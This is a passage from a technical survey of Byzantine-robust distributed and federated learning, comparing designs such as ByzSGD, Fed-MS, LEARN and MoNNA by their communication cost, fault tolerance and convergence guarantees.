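| Replicated servers | 88–544% | 14–292% |
| No server | 161–1,135% | 24–429% |

Guerraoui and colleagues attribute the figures in the last row to the single-server deployment, but they already list different figures for it. This is almost certainly a misprint for the serverless deployment.

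In the first row, a single robust server exchanges as many vectors with its workers as an ordinary one, yet training on CPUs took up to almost six times as long. Extra servers can't be the cause, and the aggregation rule adds little. For ResNet-50 on CPUs, aggregation accounted for less than 11 per cent of the overhead and communication for more than 75 per cent. Much of the slowdown probably comes from moving vectors in and out of TensorFlow.

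Guerraoui and colleagues report an overhead of 53 per cent for tolerating Byzantine servers as well as Byzantine workers. In the ResNet-50 test, replicated servers spent 42 per cent more time on communication than a single robust server. With 18 workers, GuanYu's message pattern requires 246 vectors per step for six servers and 36 for one, almost seven times as many. The traffic through each server's own connection rises only from 36 vectors to 46, or 28 per cent. The measured 42 per cent is much closer to this 28 per cent than to the nearly sevenfold rise in total traffic, which supports the argument that the busiest connection limits speed in a data centre.

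Byzantine-tolerant replicated servers were 1 to 42 per cent slower than the crash-tolerant deployment on CPUs, and at most 22 per cent slower on GPUs. An operator who already keeps spare servers in case one fails would therefore lose only that much speed by defending against corrupt ones too. However, ResNet-50 was up to 10 per cent less accurate after Byzantine-robust training than after ordinary PyTorch training, while crash-tolerant training lost no accuracy.

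El Mhamdi and colleagues predicted that communication would matter more on GPUs, because the computation between messages is shorter. The GPU slowdowns in the table are smaller than the CPU ones, but this doesn't refute the prediction, since the GPU runs also used fewer machines, a different framework and a different rule. The GPU runs had only three servers, which is too few for ByzSGD or LiuBei.

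Guerraoui and colleagues also found that configuring the system to tolerate more Byzantine workers hardly changed throughput when the total number of workers stayed the same. Tolerating one Byzantine server instead of none added 33 per cent overhead, and tolerating more reduced throughput further. Adding workers increased the data processed per second in every deployment except the serverless one, whose traffic grows with the square of the number of machines.

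Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Making Byzantine Decentralized Learning Efficient*, write that robust methods for serverless training can add so much overhead that they cancel the benefit of distributing the work. By the *Garfield* figures, one CPU machine takes 1.6 seconds per gradient and could compute the gradients of all 18 workers in about 29 seconds, so a distributed step saves time only if it takes less than that. With processors ten times as fast, the limit falls to about 3 seconds, but the messages stay just as large. Hospitals may still want to train together when it saves no time, because none of them could collect all the data on one machine.

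### Ways to reduce the traffic

The Garfield library sends full vectors without compression. Rounding every number from four bytes to one would cut every design's traffic by the same factor of four, taking asynchronous ByzSGD's ordinary ResNet-50 step from 18.0 to 4.5 GB. But rounding also adds errors to the honest gradients, and MDA tolerates only limited noise.

Another common form of compression sends only the largest entries of each gradient, which does not work with the coordinate-wise median. If each of 20 workers sends its largest 1 per cent of entries and the servers treat the rest as zero, most positions will have more zeros than other values, so the median there is zero and most of the model never changes. The workers could avoid this by using a shared random seed to choose the same positions as each other at each step.

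Sharding, which means splitting the model among servers, reduces the load on the servers' connections but not on the workers'. If an operator cuts ResNet-50 into five equal pieces and gives each piece its own group of five servers, each of the 25 servers handles 8 vectors' worth of data per step in asynchronous ByzSGD instead of 40. A worker still handles ten vectors' worth, because five servers need a copy of every piece. The median works on each piece separately, but MDA needs distances between whole gradients, so the groups would have to exchange the distances for their own pieces. Each group can also tolerate only one Byzantine server, so an attacker who controls two in the same group could corrupt that piece of the model.

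Machines can also add up their gradients without a server, using all-reduce. Each machine sums one piece of the gradient for the whole group and sends the result to the others. With 20 machines, each one sends slightly less than two full gradients' worth of data per step and receives the same amount, and this barely changes as the group grows. Ordinary all-reduce has no defence against a machine that sends a wrong sum. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) adds cryptographic checks and needs no trusted machine. The amount of extra data the checks send doesn't depend on the size of the model. The protocol assumes that all participants can access the training data, so hospitals that can't share patient records can't use it.

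## Federated learning with several untrusted servers

In ByzSGD, every worker sends its gradient to every server after each mini-batch, and all workers draw their data from the same source. Phones, cameras and hospitals rarely meet these conditions because their uplinks are slow, their data differ, and they usually take several training steps between messages. Federated designs with several servers therefore need to limit uploads and tolerate differences between honest clients' updates.

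### Slow uplinks and local steps

Many clients can receive data much faster than they can send it. For example, a client that sends at 10 megabits per second and receives at 100 would need 72 seconds to upload a ResNet-50 model of 89.8 MB, and 12 minutes to upload it to ten servers. Downloading ten such models would take only 72 seconds. Uploading to every server is therefore impractical for this client, even though it can download from all of them.

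Local steps reduce communication because a client that takes 20 steps per round sends one model instead of 20 gradients. But they also move honest clients' models away from each other, which is called client drift. For example, one client has the loss θ²/2 and another has (θ − 6)²/2. Both start from θ = 3, which minimizes their average loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes them to 2.7 and 3.3. After 20 steps they are at about 0.4 and 5.6, both far from their average, which is still 3.

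Drift weakens defences that compare models. For example, LiuBei's distance test might reject an honest server because each client's own prediction would be far from the correct average.

### A floor on the error

When clients hold different data, a corrupt client can pass for an honest one with unusual data. Suppose five clients train a one-parameter model and at most one of them is corrupt. Each client's loss is (θ − a)²/2, so its own best model is a. Four clients report a = 0 and the fifth reports a = 10. Two explanations fit these reports:

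- The fifth client is corrupt. The honest clients all have their minimum at 0, so the best model for them is 0.
- The fifth client is honest, and one of the other four is corrupt. The honest clients have their minimums at 0, 0, 0 and 10, so the best model for them is 2.5.

The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so it has to return the same value. If it returns 0, it is wrong by 2.5 in the second case. If it returns 1.25, it is wrong by 1.25 in both. More training, larger batches or a smaller learning rate don't help, because they don't reveal which client is corrupt.

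This example also gives the lower limit on κ from the first section. In the first case the honest clients agree perfectly, so any rule with a finite κ must output 0. In the second case, that output has a squared error of 6.25, and the honest clients' average squared distance from their mean is 18.75, so κ must be at least 6.25/18.75 = 1/3.

Published results show the same limit. According to *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026), Byzantine clients make it impossible to minimise the loss that the system would have had without faults. Researchers usually try to minimise the average loss of the honest clients instead, but the example shows that even this is impossible. The RAGA method in *Federated Learning Resilient to Byzantine Attacks and Data Heterogeneity* (2025) converges quickly on strongly convex (bowl-shaped) losses if malicious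 clients hold less than half of the data, but it reaches the true optimum only as the differences between clients' data diminish.

Replicating the server doesn't lower this floor. Ten honest servers that receive the same five reports and use the same rule all produce the same error, so a client can't detect it by comparing their models.

### Fed-MS: one upload and many downloads

Qi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fed-MS*, deal with corrupt servers alone. Their setting is edge computing, where small servers stand close to the clients, often outdoors, and are easier to attack than machines in a data centre. There are K clients, all honest, and P servers, of which B are Byzantine. The clients know B but not which servers are corrupt. In each round:

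1. Every client takes E steps of SGD on its own data.
2. Every client picks one server at random and uploads its model to that server only. Each honest server averages the models it receives.
3. Every server sends its average to all the clients. For each parameter, a client drops the B lowest and the B highest of the P values and averages the rest. It starts the next round from this trimmed mean.

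Corrupt servers may know the whole history of training and send different models to different clients. Suppose two of ten servers are corrupt, and the honest ones hold 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The corrupt servers send very low numbers to one client, which drops them along with 6 and 7 and averages the rest to get 2.5. They send very high numbers to another client, which drops them along with 0 and 1 and gets 4.5. The two clients now start from different models, but both models lie within the range of the honest servers' values.

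Qi and colleagues state their condition as B ≤ P/2. At exactly half, the trimmed mean would drop every value, so P has to be at least 2B + 1. With ten servers, Fed-MS tolerates four corrupt ones, while ByzSGD tolerates only two. Fed-MS needs fewer servers because its clients wait for every server, which requires a synchronous network, and because its servers rebuild their models from the clients' uploads each round instead of keeping them, so no gather step is necessary.

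With 50 clients and ten servers, a round of Fed-MS takes 50 uploads, the same as with one server. Uploading to every server would take 500. The claim that Fed-MS communicates no more than a single-server system is true only of uploads, because the clients download 500 models per round instead of 50.

Qi and colleagues describe their work as the first on federated learning with Byzantine servers. GuanYu had covered Byzantine servers and workers five years earlier, but not local steps, data that differs between workers, or sparse uploads.

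### The convergence proof

The theorem in *Fed-MS* limits how far the average loss F at step t can be above its minimum F*:

E[F(wₜ) − F*] ≤ L / (2μ(γ + t)) · (4Δ + γμ²‖w₁ − w*‖²)

Here wₜ is the average of the clients' models, w* is the best model, the curvature of the loss lies between μ and L, and γ is a constant. The right-hand side shrinks like 1/t, the usual rate for federated averaging without corrupt machines. Δ is the sum of five error terms, which come from differences between clients' data, mini-batch noise, local steps, sparse uploads and corrupt servers. The last three are multiples of E²G², where G is an upper bound on the length of a gradient.

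With 50 clients and ten servers, the multiple is 8 for local steps and about 0.3 for sparse uploads. For corrupt servers it is 4P/(P − 2B)², where B of the P servers are corrupt. This comes to 1.1 with two corrupt servers, 2.5 with three and 10 with four. By this bound, corrupt servers have little effect until they approach half of the total.

The theorem assumes that every client's loss is strongly convex, which is not true of the neural network in the experiments. More seriously, the theorem is wrong when clients' data differ, even if all its assumptions hold.

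Suppose 25 clients have the loss θ²/2 and the other 25 have (θ − 6)²/2, so the average loss is lowest at θ = 3. Each of the ten servers averages the models of five random clients. If three are of the first kind and two of the second, the server's model moves towards 2.4, and with the opposite mix it moves towards 3.6. Some servers get more lopsided groups. Two of the ten servers are corrupt and send a very low number in every round. Each client drops those two numbers and the two highest honest models, then averages the six lowest honest ones. On average, these six move towards about 2.5, so training settles near 2.5 instead of 3. Changing the learning rate only changes how quickly this happens.

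The mistake is in how the proof combines the filter's error in the current round with the distance that remains from earlier rounds. Qi and colleagues add the squares of the two but omit the cross term, which is twice their product. In ordinary federated averaging, that term is zero on average because random client sampling produces errors in all directions. A corrupt server can push in the same direction every time, so the term may not average to zero. Qi and colleagues call the trimmed mean a "biased estimate" but still drop the term.

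Another step assumes that all clients start each round from the same model, which equivocating servers can prevent. This gap is probably easier to repair, since the servers' averaging pulls the clients' models back together in the next round.

This error arises because honest servers receive uploads from different clients, so it is avoidable, unlike the floor from corrupt clients. If every client uploaded to all ten servers, the eight honest servers would compute the same average, and the trimmed mean would return it exactly, whatever the corrupt servers sent. In the example, the error is about 0.5 with one upload per client, 0.26 with three and 0.17 with five, so a few extra uploads remove much of it.

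### Four attacks by corrupt servers

Qi and colleagues tested Fed-MS with 50 clients and ten servers, training the image classifier MobileNet V2 on CIFAR-10 for 20 rounds of three local iterations. Two of the ten servers were corrupt and used one of these attacks:

- *Noise*: adding random noise to the correct average.
- *Random*: replacing every parameter with a random number between −10 and 10.
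- *Safeguard*: subtracting 0.6 times the latest change in the model.
- *Backward*: sending the average from two rounds earlier.

Fed-MS reached 73–76% accuracy under all four attacks, although the abstract gives 76% as the minimum. Without any attack, Fed-MS and plain federated averaging both reached about 75%. Under the random and safeguard attacks, plain averaging reached no more than 20%. A version of Fed-MS that dropped only the highest and lowest values did equally badly under those two attacks, because two corrupt servers can both send a low value and only one of the two is trimmed.

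The safeguard result doesn't fit the formula in the paper. Subtracting 0.6 times the latest change leaves 40 per cent of the round's progress. If two servers in ten do this, plain averaging still keeps 88 per cent of the progress, which should slow training slightly but not ruin it. Qi and colleagues probably ran a stronger attack than the one they describe.

A second set of runs varied the share of corrupt servers using the noise attack. Plain averaging fell from 48% accuracy with one corrupt server to 25% with three, while Fed-MS stayed at about 75%. When the image classes were spread most unevenly among the clients, Fed-MS reached about 70%, eight points less than with nearly identical data. Plain averaging also improved by about ten points as the data became more alike, so part of this gap is not due to the filter.

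These tests show that the filter removes crude corruption. They are weaker evidence of how it handles persistent bias, because the noise and random attacks push in a different direction every round and their effects mostly cancel out. An attack that always pushes the same parameters the same way, as in the example that ended at 2.5, would test this better. A comparison with full uploads would show how much accuracy is lost with sparse ones.

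### What a corrupt client could do

Qi and colleagues leave corrupt clients to future work, and Fed-MS has no protection against them. Each server takes a plain average of about five models, so one corrupt client can set its server's average to any value. That server then counts as corrupt for the clients' filter. The protocol doesn't prevent a corrupt client from uploading to all ten servers and corrupting every average at once.

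An obvious fix is for the servers to use a median instead of an average, but its effect depends on who chooses each client's server. Suppose 10 of 50 clients are corrupt. The 40 honest clients choose at random, so each server receives updates from about four of them.

- If corrupt clients may upload to every server, they outvote the honest clients ten to four everywhere.
- If each client can upload to only one server but may choose which, five corrupt clients can outvote four honest ones, so they can take over two servers.
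- If a public lottery assigns five clients to each server, a given server has a corrupt majority in just under 5 per cent of rounds. That is about one server every two rounds.

A hash of the client's identity and the round number could serve as the lottery, and every server could check it. An operator would then set B higher than the expected number of corrupt servers, to allow for servers that corrupt clients take over by chance. Differing data would still cause both kinds of error at the servers.

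*Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* (2026) reduces uploads differently, by having clients share only part of the model with one central server. Clients could also send different parts to different servers, but a server can filter a parameter only if enough clients send it that parameter.

### Edge servers below a cloud server

In hierarchical federated learning, clients send their models to nearby edge servers, and a cloud server combines the edge servers' averages into the global model. According to *Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning* (2024), this gives attackers more ways to interfere with training, because edge servers as well as clients can be malicious. A corrupt edge server can replace the contributions of all the clients below it.

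In *SHFL* (2024), the edge servers select which clients to include, and the cloud server combines the edge models in a way that limits the effect of poisoned updates. This protects against corrupt clients, but everyone still has to trust the single cloud server.

Filtering at two levels can also tolerate fewer corrupt clients than filtering once. Suppose 25 clients report to five edge servers, five clients each, and both levels use the median. An attacker needs three clients at each of three edge servers, nine in total, compared with 13 for a single median over all the clients. If the attacker already controls one edge server, six corrupt clients, three at each of two other servers, are enough.

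### Committees and rotating coordinators

Some recent designs replace the cloud server with a group of machines. In *ByzTierFL* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the system sorts clients into tiers by the speed of their connections and the quality of their data. The clients in a tier combine their models into one, weighting each client by its number of samples. A committee then screens the tier models. A model passes if

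- its contribution score, based on past gains in accuracy, is above half of the median score,
- its Krum score does not mark it as an outlier, and
- at least two thirds of the committee vote for it.

The global model is the average of the models that pass, weighted by contribution. The machines store the models in a distributed file system and put only their 32-byte hashes on a blockchain, so anyone can detect a later change. Xu and colleagues report more than 90% accuracy with 20% of the clients Byzantine, and rounds 65.8% shorter than in an earlier blockchain-based system.

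They claim that the design works as long as fewer than a third of the machines are Byzantine. Three details make this doubtful. Their example of a consensus protocol for the blockchain is Raft, which tolerates crashed machines but not Byzantine ones. The aggregators submit their own contribution scores, with no upper limit, so a corrupt aggregator could dominate the average by submitting a plausible model with a huge score, unless the committee recalculates the scores. Finally, weighted averaging within a tier lets one corrupt client spoil the tier's model, and the committee can then at best discard the whole tier, including the honest clients' work. Their overview also allows a median within tiers, which would be safer.

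In *Blockchain-Assisted Privacy-Preserving and Robust Federated Learning in Edge Computing*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) aim to resist malicious clients and malicious edge servers at once. Clients encrypt their updates and upload them sparsely to save bandwidth, and the edge servers maintain a blockchain that protects the global model from tampering. The two-layer defence uses truth discovery and secure cosine similarity, which compares the directions of updates without decrypting them. Truth discovery usually means estimating a value from several sources, giving more weight to those close to the estimate, and repeating. Shen and colleagues report that the design resists both targeted and untargeted poisoning, whether clients hold similar or differing data.

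A filter that accepts only gradients with similar directions can reject honest clients when their data differ. In the example that ended at 2.5, the two kinds of client have gradients of 3 and −3 at the best model, θ = 3. These gradients point in opposite directions, so the filter would reject half of the honest clients there.

A group can also take turns as coordinator instead of relying on a fixed server. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator* (Argyrou, Bahroun and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train a detector on footage from indoor cameras, which is too sensitive to collect in one place. The aggregation uses past behaviour to evict attackers that a filter misses in any single round. Compressing updates up to tenfold caused little loss of accuracy. The rotating version matched a fixed server in accuracy and detection speed, and it also ran on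 six separate cloud machines.

Rotation limits how often a corrupt machine is in charge, but by itself it doesn't limit what that machine does as coordinator. If one of six machines is corrupt and the others accept whatever the coordinator sends, it can replace the model every sixth round. The others therefore need to check what they receive, but the tests that LiuBei's workers run on a pulled model are less reliable in federated learning because honest clients' updates differ.

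### Corrupt clients and corrupt servers together

A design can use several servers without tolerating corrupt ones. *DP2Guard* (2025) uses two servers that jointly aggregate the updates, but it assumes that both follow the protocol and do not collude, though each may try to infer clients' data from what it receives. The second server is there for privacy, and with only two servers, an honest one could not outvote a corrupt one.

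| System | Clients upload to | Corrupt clients | Corrupt servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous ByzSGD | every server | fewer than a third | fewer than a third |
| Fed-MS | one random server | none | fewer than half |
| SHFL | an edge server | yes | none |
| DP2Guard | two servers | up to half | none |
| ByzTierFL | their tier | 20% in tests | fewer than a third, as claimed |
| Shen and colleagues | an edge server | yes | yes |

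In the table, only ByzSGD, ByzTierFL and the design by Shen and colleagues cover both Byzantine servers and Byzantine workers. The last two fit federated learning better, but each depends on a group of servers that keeps a blockchain consistent, which brings back the rounds of voting that the EPFL group wanted to avoid. PRoVeFL, which detects misbehaving servers, also covers both, but a corrupt server can stop it.

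## From replicated servers to training with no server

Six hospitals that want to train a model together may not find five independent operators to run replicated servers, but they can run the servers themselves. If each hospital's machine is both a worker and a server, they need no dedicated servers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues listed this setting among ByzSGD's open questions. They expected their algorithms to apply to it directly, but left open how to do this with little communication and with guarantees for machines that hold different data.

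### Giving every machine both roles

Suppose n machines each hold their own data and their own copy of the model, and up to f of them are Byzantine. ByzSGD's asynchronous loop then becomes:

1. Each machine computes a mini-batch gradient at its own model and sends it to all the others.
2. Each machine waits for n − f gradients, counting its own, combines them with MDA and updates its model.
3. Every T steps, each machine also sends its model to all the others, waits for n − f models, counting its own, and moves to their coordinate-wise median.

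MDA and the gather step carry over unchanged. Workers no longer need most of their defences against corrupt servers, because each machine is both worker and server, so it starts from its own model and downloads no models in an ordinary step.

Merging the roles also changes which attacks the system survives. ByzSGD limits the number of Byzantine machines in each role separately. With five servers and 20 workers, an attacker who controls two servers, or 8 per cent of the 25 machines, exceeds the limit. If all 25 machines have both roles, the requirement of 3f + 2 machines allows any seven to be Byzantine.

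Two of ByzSGD's weaknesses also carry over. An adversary who controls message delays can still stop the median from drawing the models together. The proof still needs all machines to draw their data from the same source, so MDA could leave out the children's clinics in the earlier example.

### Averaging agreement

The group addressed both problems two months after the ByzSGD paper. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, reduce serverless training to a simpler problem that they call averaging agreement. Each honest machine starts with a vector. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two honest vectors, and let N be a whole number that the user chooses. An algorithm solves C-averaging agreement if, whatever the Byzantine machines do,

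- the honest machines' outputs are at most Δ/2ᴺ apart, and
- the average of the honest outputs is at most C·Δ from the average of the honest inputs.

For algorithms that use randomness, both limits apply to expected squared distances. Each condition is easy to meet alone. If every machine outputs zero, the outputs agree perfectly but may be far from the average. If every machine keeps its own vector, the average doesn't change but the machines never agree.

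This goal is weaker than approximate agreement, because an output may lie outside the range of the honest inputs as long as the average stays close. 3f + 1 machines are enough to achieve it, however many parameters the model has.

### Why the two problems are equivalent

El-Mhamdi and colleagues define the goal of training using K, the largest distance between two honest machines' true gradients at the same model, which measures how much the machines' data differ. A training algorithm reaches the goal for a constant C if the honest models end up as close together as the user likes and the gradient of the average honest loss, taken at the average of those models, has norm at most about C·K.

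Their algorithm, LEARN, turns any method for averaging agreement into a training algorithm with the same C. In step t:

1. Each machine computes a gradient at its own model.
2. The machines run averaging agreement on the gradients, with N equal to log₂ t rounded up. The resulting gradients are at most 1/t times as far apart as the original ones.
3. Each machine updates its model with its own result.
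4. The machines run averaging agreement on the models with N = 1, which at least halves the distance between them.

Since the updates differ less and less and step 4 keeps halving the remaining gap, the models converge to one another even with a constant learning rate, whereas ByzSGD's proof needs a decreasing one. LEARN increases the batch size during training to reduce mini-batch noise. At the end, the machines use a shared random seed to pick one of the steps, and each returns its model from that step.

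Conversely, any algorithm that trains without a server can also make machines approximately agree on the average of their vectors x₁, x₂ and so on. Machine j uses the loss ½‖θ − xⱼ‖², whose gradient is θ − xⱼ. Two machines' gradients then differ by exactly the difference between their vectors, so K equals Δ. The gradient of the average loss is θ minus the average vector. Training reduces the norm of this gradient to at most about C·K, which puts the models within about C·Δ of the average.

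Any limit on averaging agreement therefore also limits serverless training. Suppose there are seven machines, one of them Byzantine, and each waits for six vectors. Four honest machines hold 0 and two hold 1. The Byzantine machine sends 0, and one of the two 1s arrives late at the machines that hold 0, so they receive five 0s and one 1. That 1 could have come from a Byzantine machine while every honest machine held 0, so they must output 0. The other two honest machines must end up close to them, although the honest average is 1/3. In general, no asynchronous algorithm can achieve C below 2f/h, where h = n − f is the number of honest machines, and no asynchronous algorithm works when n ≤ 3f.

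The equivalence holds only when the machines' data differ, so that K is above zero. If all machines draw from the same source, a simpler algorithm does better. Each machine takes a step with its own gradient, and the machines then run averaging agreement once, on the models. This can make the gradient arbitrarily small, whatever C is. The equivalence also covers only the final error, so a method with a good C may still need far too many messages or gradients.

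### MDA against an adversary who controls the delays

MDA, repeated over several exchanges, solves averaging agreement with 6f + 1 machines. The median can fail with the same number. Suppose six honest machines hold 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10, a seventh is Byzantine, and each machine waits for six values. The Byzantine machine sends 0 to the machines at 0, and the value from one of the machines at 10 reaches them too late to count. They have four 0s and two 10s, so their median is 0. In the same way, the machines at 10 can end up with four 10s and two 0s, so their median is 10. If this happens in every exchange, the two groups never get closer.

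MDA averages five of the six values. Any five include at least one 10, so a machine at 0 moves to 2 or 4, depending on which five it averages. A machine at 10 moves to 8 or 6. Whatever the Byzantine machine sends and whichever message is late, all six honest machines end up between 2 and 8.

The general argument needs no assumption about delivery patterns:

1. Each machine averages n − 2f vectors. At least n − 3f of these are honest, and no two are more than Δ apart.
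2. If n is more than 5f, any two machines' groups have an honest vector in common. Every vector in either group is within Δ of it.
3. The groups may differ in up to f hostile vectors, which can be 2Δ apart, and in up to 2f honest ones, which can be Δ apart.
4. The two averages are therefore at most 4f/(n − 2f) times Δ apart. This is less than Δ when n is more than 6f.

With six machines, both the argument and MDA fail. Suppose the honest machines hold −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1, and each waits for five values. The Byzantine machine sends −1.99 to the machines at −1, and one of the 1s arrives late. The tightest four values are then −1.99, −1, −1 and 0, which average −0.9975. The same attack with the signs reversed moves the machines at 1 to 0.9975, and the machine at 0 can stay there. The Byzantine machine can make these movements arbitrarily small.

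MDA also needs many exchanges when n is close to the minimum. With 20 machines, one of them Byzantine, a single exchange halves the distance between models, and LEARN needs nine exchanges of gradients at step 1,000. With three Byzantine machines, halving the distance takes five exchanges, and the gradients at step 1,000 take 49.

### Trimmed means and a single value for everyone

The second algorithm is the trimmed mean with reliable broadcast, described in the earlier section on medians. It needs only 3f + 1 machines, the fewest possible. Reliable broadcast forces a Byzantine machine to send everyone the same vector, and any two honest machines end up with at least n − f vectors in common.

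These rules defeat the attack that stalled the median among six servers. The honest machines hold 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10, and the Byzantine machine must now send every machine the same value, say 0. A machine that receives all six values drops the lowest and the highest, averages 0, 0, 5 and 10, and gets 3.75. A machine that misses one of the 10s averages 0, 0 and 5 and gets 1.67. If some machines miss a 10, none can miss a 0, because a machine missing a 10 and a machine missing a 0 would share only four values. The range therefore falls from 10 to about 2.1. The proof shows that each exchange multiplies the range of every parameter by at most f/(n − 2f), which is 1/4 here.

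The extra rules add a lot of traffic. If 20 machines repeat every vector they receive to all the others, one exchange requires sending more than 7,000 vectors instead of 380. Repeating only hashes of the vectors would remove most of this traffic.

### How much error the guarantees allow

The table gives the constant C that El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove for 20 machines, each waiting for n − f vectors.

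| Byzantine machines | MDA | Trimmed mean | Lowest possible C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.89 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 3.97 | 2.91 | 0.35 |
| 6 | no guarantee | 6.41 | 0.86 |

When Byzantine machines are rare, MDA's constant is close to 3f/h, one and a half times the lowest possible value. The constant gets much worse near the limit of n = 6f. The trimmed mean's constant is 4f/√h, where the square root comes from converting a bound on each parameter's range into a bound on Euclidean distance.

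A machine that trains alone can reach a model where its own gradient is zero. No other honest gradient there is longer than K, so the average honest gradient isn't either. By this measure, a guarantee with C above 1 allows a worse model than training alone. With one Byzantine machine, MDA's guarantee is better than training alone only with at least nine machines, and the trimmed mean's only with at least 18. The six hospitals could use the trimmed mean, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they would gain anything by working together. These are worst-case limits, and a real attack may do much less damage.

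### One exchange of models per step

LEARN needs a lot of computation as well as many messages. In step t, each machine uses a batch of t examples until the batch reaches a preset size. Over 2,000 steps, each machine can compute up to 2,001,000 per-example gradients.

In *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) replace the growing batches with momentum. In their algorithm, MoNNA, each machine keeps a running average of its gradients and uses it to update its own model. It then sends the new model to all the others and waits for n − f − 1 of their models. It discards the f models farthest from its own and averages the rest with its own. A signature scheme stops Byzantine machines from sending different models to different recipients.

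Machines running MoNNA send no gradients. Each machine compares the models it receives with its own, which avoids MDA's search through thousands of subsets. El-Mhamdi and colleagues had already suggested that, with at least 7f + 1 machines, each machine could filter gradients by comparing them with its own. A dedicated server can't do this because it has no gradient of its own.

If n is at least 11f, the expected squared gradient after T steps is at most of the order of

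√( σ²(1 + f) / (nT) ) + (f/n)·ζ²

where σ² limits the noise in one gradient and ζ² limits the average squared distance of the honest machines' true gradients from their mean. The first term disappears with more steps, and reaching a given level takes 1 + f times as many gradients as training without Byzantine machines. The second term remains, and no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor. With more exchanges per step, about log n of them, MoNNA works whenever n is more than 5f, but it then needs (1 + f)² times as many gradients. For two Byzantine machines, the choice is between 22 machines that compute three times as many gradients and 11 machines that compute nine times as many.

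The constant hidden in the second term is very large. For 20 machines, one of them Byzantine, the full theorem gives a bound of about 5,500ζ² on the remaining error, while a machine that trained alone could be off by at most 19ζ², by the same reasoning as before. So MoNNA's theorem shows how the error scales, but its bound is too loose to be useful for a group of this size.

The experiments are more encouraging. Farhadkhani and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 machines, three of them Byzantine, and tried four attacks, including the one from *A Little Is Enough*. MoNNA nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary training without attackers. LEARN computed 20 times as many gradients but stayed at around 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. LEARN ran without momentum, as its designers specify. They had measured its accuracy only without attacks.

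The test has two limitations. MoNNA used one exchange per step, for which its theorem would require 33 machines, so its success shows that the algorithm can work outside its proven range. The Byzantine machines' messages always arrived first, but the honest messages that filled the remaining places were random, rather than chosen to keep the honest models apart as in the attack that stalls the median.

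### The geometric median

In *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) aim instead for the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. A few extreme vectors move it much less than they move an average. They assume a synchronous network with reliable broadcast, in which fewer than a third of the machines are Byzantine.

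They first show that familiar methods fail here. Krum's output can be arbitrarily bad as an estimate of the honest machines' geometric median. If the machines find the tightest group of vectors, as MDA does, and take that group's geometric median, they may never reach agreement.

Their own method confines each machine's output to a box. For each parameter, a machine discards as many of the lowest and highest values as could be hostile, and the remaining ranges form one box. It then computes the geometric median of every subset of n − f vectors and forms a second box around those medians. The machine takes the midpoint of the boxes' overlap as its new vector, and the machines repeat this until their vectors are close enough to each other.

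Cambus and colleagues prove that the machines converge to a result within a factor of 2√d of the best possible approximation, where d is the number of parameters. That factor is about 2,650 for ByzSGD's default classifier, which has 1.76 million parameters. Like MDA, the method has to go through every subset. In tests with ten clients, one of them Byzantine, and with data that differed between clients, it reached more than 78% accuracy in every setting. It withstood reversed gradients better than methods based on averages. These results support the geometric median as a target, but one attacker among ten clients is a mild test, and the method needs at least as many machines as the trimmed mean.

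### What training without a server costs

The table compares the designs when 20 machines hold data. The vector counts are for systems that tolerate one Byzantine machine in each role they protect, and LEARN's counts are for step 1,000.

| Design | Who must be honest | Most Byzantine machines tolerated | Vectors per step | Vectors per data holder | Where the data sit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trusted server, synchronous | the server and over half of the workers | 9 workers | 40 | 2 | with the workers |
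| Asynchronous ByzSGD, 5 servers | over two thirds of the servers and of the workers | 1 server and 6 workers | 200 | 10 | with the workers, from one source |
| MoNNA, one exchange | at least 10 in 11 machines | 1 | 380 | 38 | on every machine, may differ |
| LEARN with MDA | over five sixths of the machines | 3 | 3,800 | 380 | on every machine, may differ |

For ResNet-50, one step of LEARN would move about 341 GB, compared with 3.6 GB for a single trusted server.

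El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured much smaller slowdowns. They compared a ten-machine system, set to tolerate one Byzantine machine, with one in which every machine sends its updates to all the others and averages what it receives. The MDA version was at most 1.7 times slower when the data came from one source, and almost three times slower when the data differed. The trimmed-mean version was more than ten times slower.

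The first figure fits the algorithm, which needs two exchanges per step in this setup when the data come from the same source. When the data differ, LEARN should need 16 exchanges per step by step 1,000, which is hard to reconcile with a threefold slowdown. The measurements were probably taken over only the first few steps, or with fewer exchanges than the proof requires. The baseline already sends everything to everyone, so the comparison also leaves out the overhead of giving up the server.

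### When a few dedicated servers are the better choice

Slow connections are the strongest reason to keep dedicated servers. The hospital whose transfers take 72 seconds per ResNet-50 step with asynchronous ByzSGD would need about four and a half minutes with MoNNA, and more than 45 minutes with LEARN at step 1,000.

Another reason is that all-to-all traffic grows with the square of the number of machines. If 500 clients exchange models directly, each step requires sending 249,500 vectors, compared with 5,000 when using five ByzSGD servers. Methods in which each machine talks to only a few neighbours avoid this growth but tolerate far fewer Byzantine machines. Farhadkhani and colleagues list one such method whose proof allows at most one Byzantine machine in 10,240.

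Dedicated servers also help when the servers are easier to protect than the data holders. Phones join and leave, and an attacker can register many of them, but five organisations can each guard one server. Synchronous ByzSGD tolerates almost half of the workers being Byzantine, while neither of LEARN's algorithms can tolerate a third of its nodes being Byzantine.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that their reduction also applies when servers and workers are separate machines, so an operator who keeps the servers can still use the newer theory. Seven servers that repeatedly apply MDA to their models, or four that use the trimmed mean with reliable broadcast, would bring those models closer together without ByzSGD's assumption about random message delivery.

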